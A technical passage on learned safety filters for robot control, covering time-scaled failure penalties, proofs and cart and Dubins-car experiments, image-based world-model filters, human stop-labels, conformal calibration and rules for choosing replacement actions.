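The safe reward l(x) is greater than 0 and at most 1. Choudhary's example is the distance from x to the failure set divided by the largest such distance in the safe region. With several limits, the distance is the one to the nearest limit. For the cart, l is 1 at the origin, 0.55 at 0.9 m and close to 0 at the limit. The formula requires a bounded safe region, since otherwise there is no largest distance.

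Discounting to the start of the episode multiplies a penalty at step t by γ^t, which cancels the γ^t in the penalty's denominator. Failure therefore always subtracts 1/(1 − γ) from the discounted return, or 100 for γ = 0.99, whether it happens at step 5 or step 500. Before failing, the robot can earn at most (1 − γ^t)/(1 − γ), which is always less than the discounted penalty. The table shows the hardest case, in which every safe step earns the full reward of 1.

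| Safe steps before failure | Score with a fixed penalty of −100 | Time-scaled penalty at that step | Score with the time-scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −80.9 | −111 | −90.4 |
| 50 | −21.0 | −165 | −60.5 |
| 69 | +0.03 | −200 | −50.0 |
| 100 | +26.8 | −273 | −36.6 |
| 200 | +73.2 | −746 | −13.4 |
| 500 | +98.7 | −15,220 | −0.7 |

The time-scaled scores all have the correct sign, but the last is so close to zero that a small error in the network could reverse it. At the start of an episode, the worst doomed state scores 100γ^k below zero, the same margin by which it scores below a safe state under Tan and colleagues' reward. The time-scaled penalty thus fixes the border at zero and allows a graded reward for safe states, but distant failures remain hard to detect.

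### Why zero separates safe from irrecoverable states

The table covers only states at the start of an episode. Consider an irrecoverable state x that the robot reaches at step s, and suppose that failure comes at step t. The safe steps in between add at most (1 − γ^(t−s))/(1 − γ). The penalty, discounted back to step s, is −γ^(−s)/(1 − γ). The value therefore satisfies

V(x) ≤ [1 − γ^(t−s) − γ^(−s)] / (1 − γ).

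Since γ^(−s) is at least 1, the right-hand side is at most −γ^(t−s)/(1 − γ), which is negative. This bound holds however the robot acts, because every sequence of actions from an irrecoverable state ends in failure.

From a safe state, some policy avoids failure and collects a positive reward at every step, so the state's value is above zero. If the episode has a maximum length T, the value is at most (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ). A state in the failure set has the value −(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ), as if the robot received −1 on every step of an episode. For T = 500 and γ = 0.99, the upper bound for a safe state is about +99, and the value of a failure state is about −99.

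The formula doesn't always produce the order shown in Choudhary's sketch of the value function, which rises steadily from the failure set, through the irrecoverable states, to the safe set. An irrecoverable state that leads to failure on the next step scores about −15,200 at step 500, far below the −99 of a failure state. The score is still negative, so a threshold of zero correctly marks the state as unsafe.

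### The filter rule and its proof

The filter compares the critic's score for the task policy's action with a threshold ε:

- If Q(x, u) > ε, the robot takes the task action u.
- If Q(x, u) ≤ ε, the robot takes the action with the highest Q-value.

The fallback policy chooses the action with the highest Q-value. Because the critic sums the safe rewards, this policy also tends to move away from the limits after preventing a failure. The graded reward is also meant to let ε adjust how readily the filter intervenes. States deeper in the safe set tend to score higher, so raising ε shrinks the region in which the filter doesn't override the task policy.

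Theorem 1 of Sue and colleagues states that with the exact Q-function and ε = 0, a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. The proof has to show that an action leading out of the safe set never scores above zero. With deterministic dynamics, the score of such an action is

Q(x, u) = r + γV(x′).

The published argument treats both terms, r and V(x′), as negative whenever x′ is not safe. V(x′) is negative in that case, but r is positive if x′ is irrecoverable, because the robot has not failed yet and still receives l(x), which is positive. A negative V(x′) alone does not guarantee a negative score. For example, if l(x) were 1 and V(x′) were −0.5, the score would be about +0.5 and the filter would accept the action.

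The bound on irrecoverable values closes this gap. The robot reaches x′ at step 1 or later, so the penalty has grown by a factor of at least 1/γ since step 0. Putting s ≥ 1 into the bound gives V(x′) < −1/γ, so γV(x′) < −1. Since l(x) is at most 1, the sum is negative. If x′ is a failure state, the reward is −1/(1 − γ) or lower, and the score is also negative.

From any safe state, at least one action leads to another safe state, and that action has a Q-value above zero. The action with the highest Q-value must then also have a value above zero, so it keeps the robot in the safe set. The theorem therefore still holds, although its original proof needed correcting.

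When the cart is at 0.9 m and moving at 2 m/s, coasting for a tenth of a second earns a reward of 0.55 but makes failure unavoidable. Even if the cart then brakes fully, it makes six more safe moves and crosses the limit on the seventh. The safe rewards add up to about 2 and the discounted penalty is −100, so coasting scores −98. Braking fully right away scores above zero because the cart can stop and return to the middle.

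With a fixed penalty, the filter would also reject coasting here, which would score about −91. The cart's speed is limited to 3 m/s and its braking to 2 m/s², so a cart that can no longer stop in time reaches the position limit within 1.5 seconds, or 15 steps. The time-scaled penalty matters for machines that can drift towards failure for much longer.

### Episode length and the dependence on time

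The penalty grows exponentially. For γ = 0.99, it is about −15,200 at step 500 and would be −2.3 million at step 1,000. Choudhary therefore limits every training episode to T steps. A higher γ slows the growth. For γ = 0.999, the penalty starts at −1,000 and reaches about −1,650 at step 500.

Such large numbers are hard for a neural network to learn. An error of 1% in a score of −15,200 is 152, which exceeds the whole range of safe scores. If training minimizes squared errors, a few late failures can dominate the training. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble, and recommend the smallest penalty that is large enough. With the time-scaled penalty, designers don't have to choose one number in advance, but late in an episode the penalty is much larger than most failures require.

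The episode limit T also weakens the theorem, because the bound holds only for failures that happen within the episode. Suppose T is 500 and the robot enters an irrecoverable state at step 480, 30 steps before an unavoidable crash. The episode ends after 20 more safe steps, so the robot never receives the penalty and the state scores above zero. The method doesn't need an assumed delay between an irrecoverable state and failure, but choosing T requires a similar assumption.

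Because the penalty depends on t, the value does too. Choudhary includes time in the state, alongside position and velocity. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that an algorithm learning a time-dependent value without time as an input cannot distinguish states that differ only in time, so the training targets conflict and the network learns an inaccurate average. On a pendulum-balancing task, an agent given the remaining time learned that its expected future reward shrinks towards the end of the episode, while one without it learned a constant value.

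In the experiments, however, Choudhary describes the states without time. The double integrator's state is its position and velocity, and the soft limb's is two bending angles and their speeds. If these lists are complete, the critic has no input that distinguishes an early failure from a late one. The penalty is 111 for a crash at step 10 and 2,039 for the same crash at step 300. If both are equally common in the data, the network learns their average, about 1,075. It then behaves like a critic with that fixed penalty, and a state that leads inevitably to failure can again score above zero if it has 246 or more safe steps left. That threshold is still much better than 69 steps, but the benefit now comes from the size of the penalty and depends on when failures occurred during training.

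Adding time to the state causes a different problem at run time. A safe state with 100 steps left in the episode can score at most 63, so a filter with a threshold of 67 would reject every action there. A robot in daily use also has no natural step 0. An engineer could set t to 0 at every decision, so that the critic always scores the next T steps. Training episodes would then need to begin in many states, including fast and dangerous ones.

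### Training the task and safety policies together

SAC and DQN learn off-policy, meaning that they can learn from actions that another policy chose. Sue and colleagues use this to train a task agent and a safety agent in the same environment. The procedure is as follows:

1. Each step of experience goes into two replay buffers, the stores of past steps from which the agents learn. The task buffer holds the step with its task reward and the safety buffer holds it with its safety reward.
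2. Each agent updates its own networks from its own buffer.
3. When the robot enters the failure set, a gate stops adding steps to the safety buffer. For the safety agent, the episode has ended.
4. The task agent continues to collect experience until the normal end of the episode.

Without the gate, the task agent would either lose the rest of each episode or fill the safety buffer with steps inside the failure set. Sharing the experience also saves simulation time, because a separate safety agent would need its own runs.

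The two agents stay separate, so an engineer can later replace the task policy and keep the filter. The Q-learning target helps because it assumes the robot takes the best next action, regardless of what the task policy would do, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues' critic predicts the risk under the robot's own policy. However, the training data still depend on the policies that collected them, so a new task policy may take the robot to states that are rare or missing in the data, where the critic's scores are less reliable.

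The gate leaves one part of the state space without data. The safety agent's episode ends at the first failure, so it never learns from steps that start inside the failure set, and the −1 in the reward's third case plays no role in the collected experience. Sue and colleagues fill the gap with a supervised loss, a training term that compares the network's output with a known answer. For failure states it is

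L = | V(x) + (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) |.

The loss is zero when the network assigns a failure state its theoretical value, which is about −99 for T = 500 and γ = 0.99. The engineer must be able to generate failure states, which is easy for a position limit but harder for damage that only a sensor can detect.

The idea comes from Tan and colleagues, who draw failure states at random and use a supervised loss to push their values towards 0, the correct value for their reward. They trained DQN on the cart-pole task for two million steps, with five runs per variant, and measured the share of states in which the learned function satisfied the conditions for a barrier function. The supervised loss raised this share from 48% to 60% for a plain network. Restricting the network's output to the possible range of values, without the supervised loss, raised it to 75%.

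The average return hardly reflected these differences. Out of a maximum of 500, the plain network reached 493 without the supervised loss and 465 with it. A policy can therefore balance the pole well even when its value function is a poor guide to which states are safe. This matters for a filter because another policy may propose actions that the trained policy would never take.

The scheme lets the robot fail during training, so it suits a simulator or a machine that tolerates failures. *FAITH*, which uses a margin-based critic, instead trains the task policy on filtered actions. It keeps a large replay buffer so that the critic still has examples of unsafe and borderline steps as the task policy changes.

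### The double integrator

The first test used a double integrator with the cart's limits on position and acceleration, and a speed limit of ±3 m/s. The simulation allowed positions up to ±4 m and speeds up to ±5 m/s, so the system could enter the failure set. The task was to reach a point at 1.8 m.

The true safe set has an exact formula for this system, and Choudhary plots it with the states that the critic scored above zero. The learned set lies entirely inside the true one, so at ε = 0 the critic marked no irrecoverable state as safe. It marked some safe states as irrecoverable, which makes the filter more cautious than necessary. With ε = 90, the accepted region was even smaller. The fallback policy also behaved sensibly near the border, pushing left when the system approached the right-hand limit at high speed.

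This result confirms that the trained network can place its zero line close enough to the correct border on a problem with two variables. It doesn't test the advantage over a fixed penalty, because a double integrator that can no longer avoid failure fails quickly. It also doesn't test the filter much because, as Choudhary points out, the goal is inside the safe set, so a task policy that learns to reach it is already safe.

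### The Dubins car

In the second test, the task conflicted with safety because the shortest route to the goal led through a forbidden zone. The test simulated a Dubins car, a simple vehicle model that moves forward at a constant speed and can only steer. The car drove at 1.2 m/s in a square that extended 2 m from the centre in each direction, and the forbidden zone was a central circle of radius 1 m. The goal was a circle of radius 0.5 m around the point (1.8 m, 1.8 m).

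Choudhary compared five methods, each trained ten times with different random seeds:

- The unfiltered task policy ignored safety.
- A second policy received a large penalty for entering the failure set.
- Lagrangian relaxation adjusted the weight of a safety constraint during training.
- Risk-sensitive policy optimization (RSPO) included the predicted risk in its training objective.
- The filtered policy combined the task policy with the learned filter, at a threshold of 67.38.

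The safety rate is the share of 100 test episodes that reached their full length without a failure. The table gives means and standard deviations over the ten runs.

| Method | Average return | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered task policy | 46.38 ± 20.37 | 1.7% ± 5.1% |
| RSPO | 13.37 ± 4.61 | 85.5% ± 13.8% |
| Filtered policy | 7.08 ± 3.37 | 100% |
| Lagrangian relaxation | 2.84 ± 2.34 | 100% |
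| Task policy with a failure penalty | −2.10 ± 8.49 | 100% |

The filter had the highest return of the three methods that never failed. Its lead over Lagrangian relaxation is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If each run had 100 test episodes, the filter completed 1,000 without a failure, but its true failure rate under the same conditions could still be as high as about 0.3%.

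The results show that the complete method, including its raised threshold, works. They do not isolate the effect of scaling the penalty with time, because none of the five methods is a filter whose critic learned from a fixed penalty. The penalty in this comparison applies to a policy that pursues the task and safety together.

That threshold is far from the theoretical value of zero. Choudhary says it was found by a search procedure, which is necessary because a trained network only approximates the exact Q-function. The team also needed a threshold of 90 on the physical soft limb. In the car test, raising the threshold made the filter safer and lowered the return, as the theory predicts.

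### Task policies that the filter had not met

A filter that works with only one task policy would save little effort, so Choudhary combined the trained filter with four other policies. Three were trained with the learning algorithms PPO, DDPG and TD3, and the fourth chose actions at random.

| Task policy | Safety rate with the filter |
|---|---|
| Trained together with the filter | 100% |
| PPO | 98.8% ± 2.3% |
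| DDPG | 100% |
| TD3 | 100% |
| Random actions | 100% |

Choudhary attributes the failures under PPO to SAC, whose fallback policy draws each action from a probability distribution and may occasionally draw a poor one when the car has little room left. That would explain why a filter can fail, but not why it failed only with PPO. Perhaps the PPO policy brought the car to the border of the safe set more often, so the fallback policy had more chances to make a mistake. A simple way to test Choudhary's explanation would be to have the fallback policy always take its most likely action.

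The results with DDPG and TD3 are stronger evidence than the perfect result with random actions that the filter can protect a policy it was not trained with, at least on the same car in the same square. A random policy often proposes bad actions, but its steering to the left and right partly cancels out, while a trained policy may head for the forbidden zone on every step.

### The price in return, and deadlock

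The filtered policy earned about 15% of the unfiltered policy's return. This overstates how much return is lost by driving safely, because the unfiltered car failed in about 98% of episodes. A fair comparison would use the return of the best policy that never fails. That return is unknown, but three features of the test suggest that the filtered policy earns less.

The first is the threshold of 67.38, which, with γ = 0.99 and long episodes, requires the safe reward to average about 0.67 over the discounted future. No point in this square is more than 0.76 m from the nearest limit, so an average of 0.67 corresponds to staying about half a metre from the limits. The centre of the goal is 0.2 m from two walls. With an exact critic, the filter would allow a brief visit there if the car could return to a safer place soon enough, but it would reject many safe routes just because they pass close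 to a limit.

The graded reward makes this worse because the safest point near the goal is at about (1.24 m, 1.24 m), outside the goal circle. When the fallback policy takes over, the reward does not favor bringing the car closer to the goal and somewhat favors steering it away.

The task policy was also trained without the filter, so it learned a route through the forbidden zone and proposes it again after each correction. Oh and colleagues' proof that filtering need not reduce performance does not apply here, both because of this training and because the filter rejects some safe actions. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two problems.

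In the worst case, the robot makes no progress. Choudhary acknowledges that separating the two policies can lead to this kind of deadlock when the task and safety conflict. For example, suppose a wheeled robot's goal lies behind a pit. The task policy drives straight at the goal, the filter turns the robot back at the edge, and the task policy drives at the pit again. There may be a safe way round, but neither policy searches for it, because the task policy does not account for the pit and the filter does not account for the goal.

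Training the task policy with the filter in place could solve this, because the policy would learn not to drive toward the pit, which earns no reward. This does not help a scripted controller, which cannot learn, and a policy trained elsewhere would need further training for each new filter.

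## Learning what counts as damage from labels, images and people

The rewards described so far all need an engineer to define the failure set: a position limit for the cart, a height and a tilt for the humanoid, and a forbidden circle for the car. Reinforcement learning then learns which actions lead to failure. This works when failure depends on a few quantities that the robot measures. It doesn't work for an arm that must lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. A person can easily recognize a spill in a photograph, but a formula for it would need the position of every sweet and the shape of the bag. Some methods therefore learn the failure signal too, from labelled images, from people who stop the robot, or from demonstrations of safe behaviour.

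### A failure classifier inside a world model

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter for the bag of sweets from camera images. It relies on a world model, a neural network that learns to predict how a scene will change after each action. The method has four steps:

1. The team records good and bad runs of the robot and trains the world model on them. An encoder compresses each camera image, together with the robot's own position readings, into a list of numbers z, the latent state. A transition model predicts the next latent state from z and the action u.
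2. People label the recorded images as failures or non-failures. A small network learns a margin g(z) from these labels. Its training penalizes any safe image that scores below +δ and any failure image that scores above −δ, where δ is a positive constant.
3. Reinforcement learning computes the safety Q-function and the fallback policy with the discounted worst-margin equation. Each practice run starts from a recorded image and continues inside the world model, so the real robot spills nothing more.
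4. At run time, the world model predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action, and the filter compares that state's value with its threshold.

The labels only have to mark failures that have already happened, because the third step finds the states that lead to them. In one simulated task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one failed run, the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen, but the value function had turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

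The team first tested the method on a problem with a known answer, a simulated car that must avoid a circle. The world model learned from 2,000 runs with random steering. For comparison, the team trained a second filter on the car's true position and the exact margin. The image-based filter wrongly rated 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe, while the second filter wrongly rated 1.1% as safe and 0.8% as unsafe. From 250 states in which the car could still avoid the circle, the image-based fallback policy succeeded 240 times and the second filter's policy 246 times. Learning from images therefore worked almost as well here, but the random runs covered the small state space well. When the team removed all right turns from the data, the filter rated states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car.

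In the block task, the filter reduced the share of runs in which the red block fell from 36% to 20%, over 50 runs. The team also trained an SQRL critic, which predicts the probability of failure, in the same world model. With a risk limit of 0.1, the block fell in 28% of runs. With a limit of 0.05, it fell in 22%, but the arm did not finish the task in 70% of runs.

For the test with a real arm and a bag of Skittles, the team recorded 1,300 runs: 1,000 with random movements, 150 in which the arm grasped the bag without a spill and 150 with a spill. The task policy had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it lifted the bag by the wrong end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter, often losing most of the bag, and in 4 of 15 with it, three times losing only a single sweet. With so few runs, the true spill rate with the filter could plausibly be anywhere from about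 11% to 52%. The filter did not hinder a second, well-trained policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

The same filter also prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognized these as bags of sweets, but the transition model had no data on how they move.

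### How a missed failure becomes an approved region

An error in the margin spreads to states far from the one with the wrong label. Suppose the cart's limit of 2 m comes from labelled camera images, and a post hides part of the rail. The annotator marks a failure only when the cart reappears at 2.3 m. The classifier then learns the margin 2.3 − x for the right-hand side instead of 2 − x. Even if Q-learning solves its equation perfectly, it solves it for the wrong margin:

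| Position and speed | Stopping point under full braking (m) | Value with the true margin | Value with the learned margin | Decision at a threshold of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m, 2 m/s | 1.60 | +0.40 | +0.70 | Accepts, correctly |
| 1.2 m, 2 m/s | 2.20 | −0.20 | +0.10 | Accepts, wrongly |
| 0 m, 3 m/s | 2.25 | −0.25 | +0.05 | Accepts, wrongly |
| 1.2 m, 2.4 m/s | 2.64 | −0.64 | −0.34 | Rejects, correctly |

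The wrong labels cover 30 cm of rail just beyond the limit. At the cart's top speed of 3 m/s, the wrongly approved states begin 2.25 m before the limit. More training cannot correct these approvals, because the Q-function is already exact for the margin it was trained on. Testing against the same labels would not reveal the error.

The harm from a missed failure also depends on how long the failure stays visible. Spilled sweets remain on the table, so a classifier that misses the first image of a spill can still catch a later one, and the minimum in the equation carries that low margin back to earlier states. If an arm knocks a glass and withdraws, the contact may appear in only one image. If the classifier misses that image, every margin along the path is positive and the filter approves the arm's whole approach to the glass. A false alarm gives a safe state a negative margin, which makes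 every state that inevitably leads to it look irrecoverable.

### States the world model has never seen

An error in the world model can hide a failure even when the classifier makes no mistake. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering one of two forbidden regions. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere. A classifier that correctly rates that place as safe would make the dangerous action look safe.

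Their method, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar situations as failures. Several networks learn to predict the next latent state from the same data. They tend to agree where data are plentiful and to disagree where data are missing. A number u measures the disagreement and enters the margin:

g̃ = min{ g(z), κ(ε − u) }.

The constant κ sets the scale. The combined margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if u exceeds the limit ε. Reinforcement learning then propagates the negative margins from both sources to earlier states.

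The team sets ε using conformal prediction, a statistical method that ranks the scores of held-out examples and places the limit at a rank that guarantees a chosen error rate for new examples of the same kind. Here it bounds how often the filter counts familiar runs as unfamiliar. In a car test whose training data contained no failures, the filter recognized 95% of the unsafe states with the calibrated limit, but only 43% after the team raised the limit by 0.3.

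A harder simulated task was to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block ended up on the bottom one. Each row of the table covers 1,000 starting positions.

| What the filter treats as failure | Success without failure | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Labelled failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Unfamiliar states, with training on successful runs only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
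| Both | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Adding unfamiliar states to the labelled failures cut failures by a third, but the filter replaced about five times as many actions and still failed in one run out of five. On a real arm playing Jenga, the team replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, and UNISafe prevented more collapses than the filter without the uncertainty term. However, the networks can agree on a wrong prediction, and Seo and colleagues point out that the model can be wrong even in situations that count as familiar.

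### Failures the camera cannot see

Some failures don't show in the images, and more data of the same kind would not help. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had an arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. The wax must not exceed 72 °C, and an ordinary camera shows the temperature only indirectly, through melting. The task policy left the pan on the plate, so the filter had to lift it before the wax got too hot. A filter with both an ordinary and an infrared camera succeeded in all 20 trials, while a filter with only the ordinary camera failed in 17 of 20.

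A simple classifier labelled 87% of the ordinary images correctly, but this figure was high mostly because safe images were more common. When both classes counted equally, its accuracy was 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The team then trained a third world model that received only ordinary images but had to reconstruct the infrared ones as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera at run time, but it acted earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures because it could not measure the heat. It had apparently learned that lifting the pan helps, which the filter trained on ordinary images alone had not. A filter can therefore detect danger and still have a fallback policy that doesn't help.

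In a second task, camera images could show a failure but weren't enough to predict it. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Using only the camera, the world model predicted a risk below 20% for more than half of the movements that then spilled rice. Kim and colleagues used conformal prediction to lower the limit on predicted risk until the filter would let few spills through. This filter checks the predicted failure probability directly and has no Q-function. Over 50 trials with a full bottle, rice spilled in 14%, with or without an added touch sensor. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed the movement in 60% of trials but the camera-only filter in just 18%, because calibration had made the camera-only filter safe enough by making it refuse most movements, including harmless ones.

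*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives a way to measure how many safe actions a filter must reject along with the unsafe ones. It sorts recorded actions into cells, each containing similar actions taken in similar latent states. A filter that makes one decision per cell can't reject the unsafe actions in a cell without also rejecting the safe ones. The "overlap" is the share of safe actions that are in a cell with at least one unsafe action. If 150 out of 1,000 safe actions are in such cells, the overlap is 15%, and any filter of this kind that rejects every unsafe action must also reject at least 15% of the safe ones. A neural classifier can still separate actions within a cell, so the overlap is a way to compare latent states, not a minimum rejection rate for every filter.

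They used it to compare three places where safety labels can enter the training: a classifier on top of a finished world model, the world model itself, and a separate encoder that learns only from the labels. In a simulated navigation task, with the same bound on accepted unsafe actions, the separate encoder had the lowest overlap. Its filter refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. A world model is trained to predict, so its encoder may discard details that matter only for safety. The separate encoder can recover those details from the image, but not information the camera never recorded, such as temperature.

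### Smoother margins from yes-or-no labels

A label shows whether a state is a failure but not how close a safe state is to one. If the cart's margin were 1 everywhere inside the limit and −1 beyond it, a cart that can stop at 0.5 m and one that can only stop at 1.99 m would both have a value of 1. That is enough for a filter that switches to the fallback policy at the last moment. But a filter based on a barrier function has to compare the safety of many similar actions, which it can't do if they all have the same value.

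Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, relate the two slopes. They proved that the steepest slope of the discounted value function is at most the steepest slope of the margin times

max{ 1, (1 − γ) / (1 − γL) }.

L limits how far apart two nearby states can move in one step, and the proof requires γL to be below 1. The result is an upper limit on how steep the value can be, so a smooth margin guarantees a smooth value, but the value may be smooth even when the margin is steep. The requirement on γL is restrictive. For the cart with steps of 0.1 s, L is about 1.05 in units of metres and metres per second, so γ would have to be below about 0.95.

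To smooth the margin without new labels, the team picks points on the line between the latent states of a safe image and a failure image. A penalty during training keeps the margin's slope at these points close to a chosen number. In a simulated driving task, the penalty reduced the largest jump in the margin between two steps from 1.2 to 0.17. The team also trains the Q-function on actions from both the task policy and the fallback policy, because it must score both at run time.

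The robot test again used a bag of Skittles, with 60 trials per method. Without a filter, the policy spilled sweets in 62% of trials and succeeded in 38%. All the filters prevented every spill. A switching filter with the smooth margin and a barrier filter with the steep margin each succeeded in 38% of trials and stalled in the rest. Only the barrier filter with the smooth margin succeeded more often, in 80% of trials.

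### People who stop the robot

Labelling thousands of images is slow, and people may disagree about what is dangerous. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs less labelling. A person watches recorded or simulated runs and stops a run at the moment it becomes unsafe. The method stores the states where the person stopped a run, along with states from safe runs. It scores a new state by its squared distance to the nearest stopped state minus its squared distance to the nearest safe one, and raises an alert if the score is at or below a limit r.

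Conformal prediction sets r. With 25 stopped runs, the method scores each stopped state against the other 24 and sorts the results. To miss at most 20% of future errors, it uses the 21st smallest score as r. A new error is equally likely to fall at any of the 26 ranks, so the alert catches it with probability at least 21/26, or about 81%. With 25 examples, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/26, or about 4%. This guarantee is an average over possible data sets and holds only while the robot keeps making the same kinds of errors.

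That condition proved important in a simulation of a quadcopter flying among obstacles that its planner did not know about. A collision ended each run, rather than a person. The original planner crashed in 52% of flights. When the team made the planner avoid the suspected region, it still crashed in 32%, because the errors moved to the corners of the obstacles. The best version used the original planner until its planned path triggered an alert, then steered towards a recorded safe flight. It crashed in 14% of 50 flights.

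A safety critic of the kind used in *Recovery RL*, trained on the same 25 failures, crashed 50% of the time. Feldman and colleagues suspect that it had to judge actions unlike any in its data. The original method used several hundred failures, followed by further practice, so this result is better evidence of how many failures a Q-function needs than of how well it works once it has them.

For the test on a real quadcopter, one of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52, for example because the quadcopter passed too close above a table or went through a ladder. In 30 real flights with the modified planner, the quadcopter flew higher over the table and avoided the ladder. The team compared these flights only with simulated flights of the original planner, so the test does not measure how much the failure rate fell.

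If two people label the runs, the team checks whether the unsafe region learned from each person's labels covers the states where the other person stopped the run. If not, the robot can avoid both regions. A person who stops runs early also moves the boundary. If they stop the cart whenever it comes within half a metre of the limit, the limit is in effect 1.5 m, and a Q-function trained on their labels would require the cart to stop half a metre earlier at every speed.

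Other methods learn from people who steer the robot back to safety, push it in a better direction or trace a safe boundary by hand. These signals contain more information than stopping the robot does, but giving them takes more effort. Engineers can also translate written instructions into formal constraints, but as Nakamura and colleagues note, such constraints have so far referred only to hand-designed state variables, so "don't spill" would still need a variable for spilling. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify the failure with an image at run time. The filter treats a latent state as a failure if its similarity to the image exceeds a calibrated threshold.

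### What safe demonstrations reveal

A robot can learn what to avoid from demonstrations that contain no failures. In inverse constraint learning, an expert performs several tasks safely, and an algorithm looks for states that the expert avoided even though they would have helped with the task. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method recovers the irrecoverable states as well as the failure set, although many researchers had assumed that it recovers only the failure set.

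An expert who never fails also never enters an irrecoverable state, because failure would follow. A rule against failure therefore permits exactly the same behaviour as a rule against both failure and irrecoverable states, so no number of safe demonstrations can show which rule the expert follows. The algorithm compares how often an unconstrained learner and the expert visit each state, and it forbids the states that only the learner visits. Those include the whole irrecoverable region. The proof assumes that the expert behaves randomly enough to visit every safe state eventually. With real data, the algorithm may also forbid a safe state that the expert happened not to visit.

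In simulation, the team inferred one constraint from about 200 demonstrations by an agile car and another from about 200 by a sluggish car. Both cars had to avoid the same round obstacle. The sluggish car's constraint covered a larger area, and both constraints resembled the irrecoverable sets that a standard solver computed.

An inferred constraint therefore depends on the demonstrator's machine. Suppose a new cart brakes at 2 m/s², so at 2 m/s it must keep 1 m from the limit. It could use a constraint from another cart directly as a filter, or treat it as a failure set and train its own Q-function:

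| Demonstrator's braking | Distance the constraint requires at 2 m/s | Used directly as a filter | Used as a failure set for a new Q-function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 2 m | Too cautious by 1 m | Too cautious by 1 m |
| 4 m/s² | 0.5 m | Approves irrecoverable states | Correct, 1 m |

Retraining thus corrects a constraint taken from a more agile robot but not one taken from a less agile robot. Qadri and colleagues expect a constraint to be too restrictive even when it is transferred from a moderately agile robot to a sluggish one. But this doesn't happen if the more agile robot can do everything the sluggish one can. Any path that keeps the sluggish robot safe forever is then also open to the more agile robot, so the path never enters the more agile robot's irrecoverable set, and the constraint doesn't forbid any part of it.

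One proposed way to recover the failure set itself is to collect demonstrations from several machines, infer a constraint from each machine's demonstrations, and keep only the states that all the constraints forbid. For carts that differ only in their brakes, those are the states forbidden to the cart with the strongest brakes. The result is close to the true failure set only if one of the carts can stop almost instantly.

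## Rejecting an action and choosing its replacement

A trained critic only scores actions, so the filter has to turn those scores into a motor command in every control cycle, often 20 to 50 times a second. Rules for doing this differ in how early they intervene, how far they depart from the task action and how much computation they need.

### Switching to the fallback policy

Sue and colleagues' filter uses the simplest rule. It sends the task action if that action's score Q(x, u) is above the threshold, and otherwise sends the fallback policy's action. This design, called a least-restrictive filter, requires one pass through the critic network, plus one pass through the fallback network if the task action is rejected.

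Some versions test the value of the current state, V(x), instead of the action's score. The two tests differ mainly because a real filter acts in steps rather than continuously. The cart at 0.9 m and 2 m/s has a value of 0.1, so a test of V(x) against zero would let it coast for a tenth of a second, after which it could no longer stop before the 2 m limit. Coasting scores −0.1, so a test of Q(x, u) rejects it. To be equally safe at this speed, the test of V(x) would need a threshold of at least 0.42, because V falls by that much in one step if the task policy accelerates.

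Whichever score it tests, the switching filter intervenes only when the score is already close to the threshold, so a small overestimate by the critic can let the robot enter an irrecoverable state. The intervention is also abrupt, because the fallback action does not depend on what the task policy proposed.

### The nearest acceptable action

Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, replaced the switch with a barrier condition on the Q-function:

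Q(x, u) ≥ βV(x), with 0 ≤ β < 1.

At every step, the robot must keep at least a fraction β of its current safety value, so the filter starts to intervene while the robot still has a safety margin. Among the actions that satisfy this condition, the filter sends the one closest to the task action.

The table compares the two rules on the cart by listing the braking that each filter applies, in m/s². The cart starts at 0.1 m with a speed of 2 m/s, both filters have an exact critic, and the task policy always proposes coasting.

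| Time (s) | Switching at a threshold of zero | Barrier condition with β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The switching filter goes from no braking to full braking in one step, releases the brake at 1.0 s and applies it fully again 0.1 s later. The barrier filter starts braking 0.2 s earlier, increases the braking gradually and stays below the full 2 m/s² over this period.

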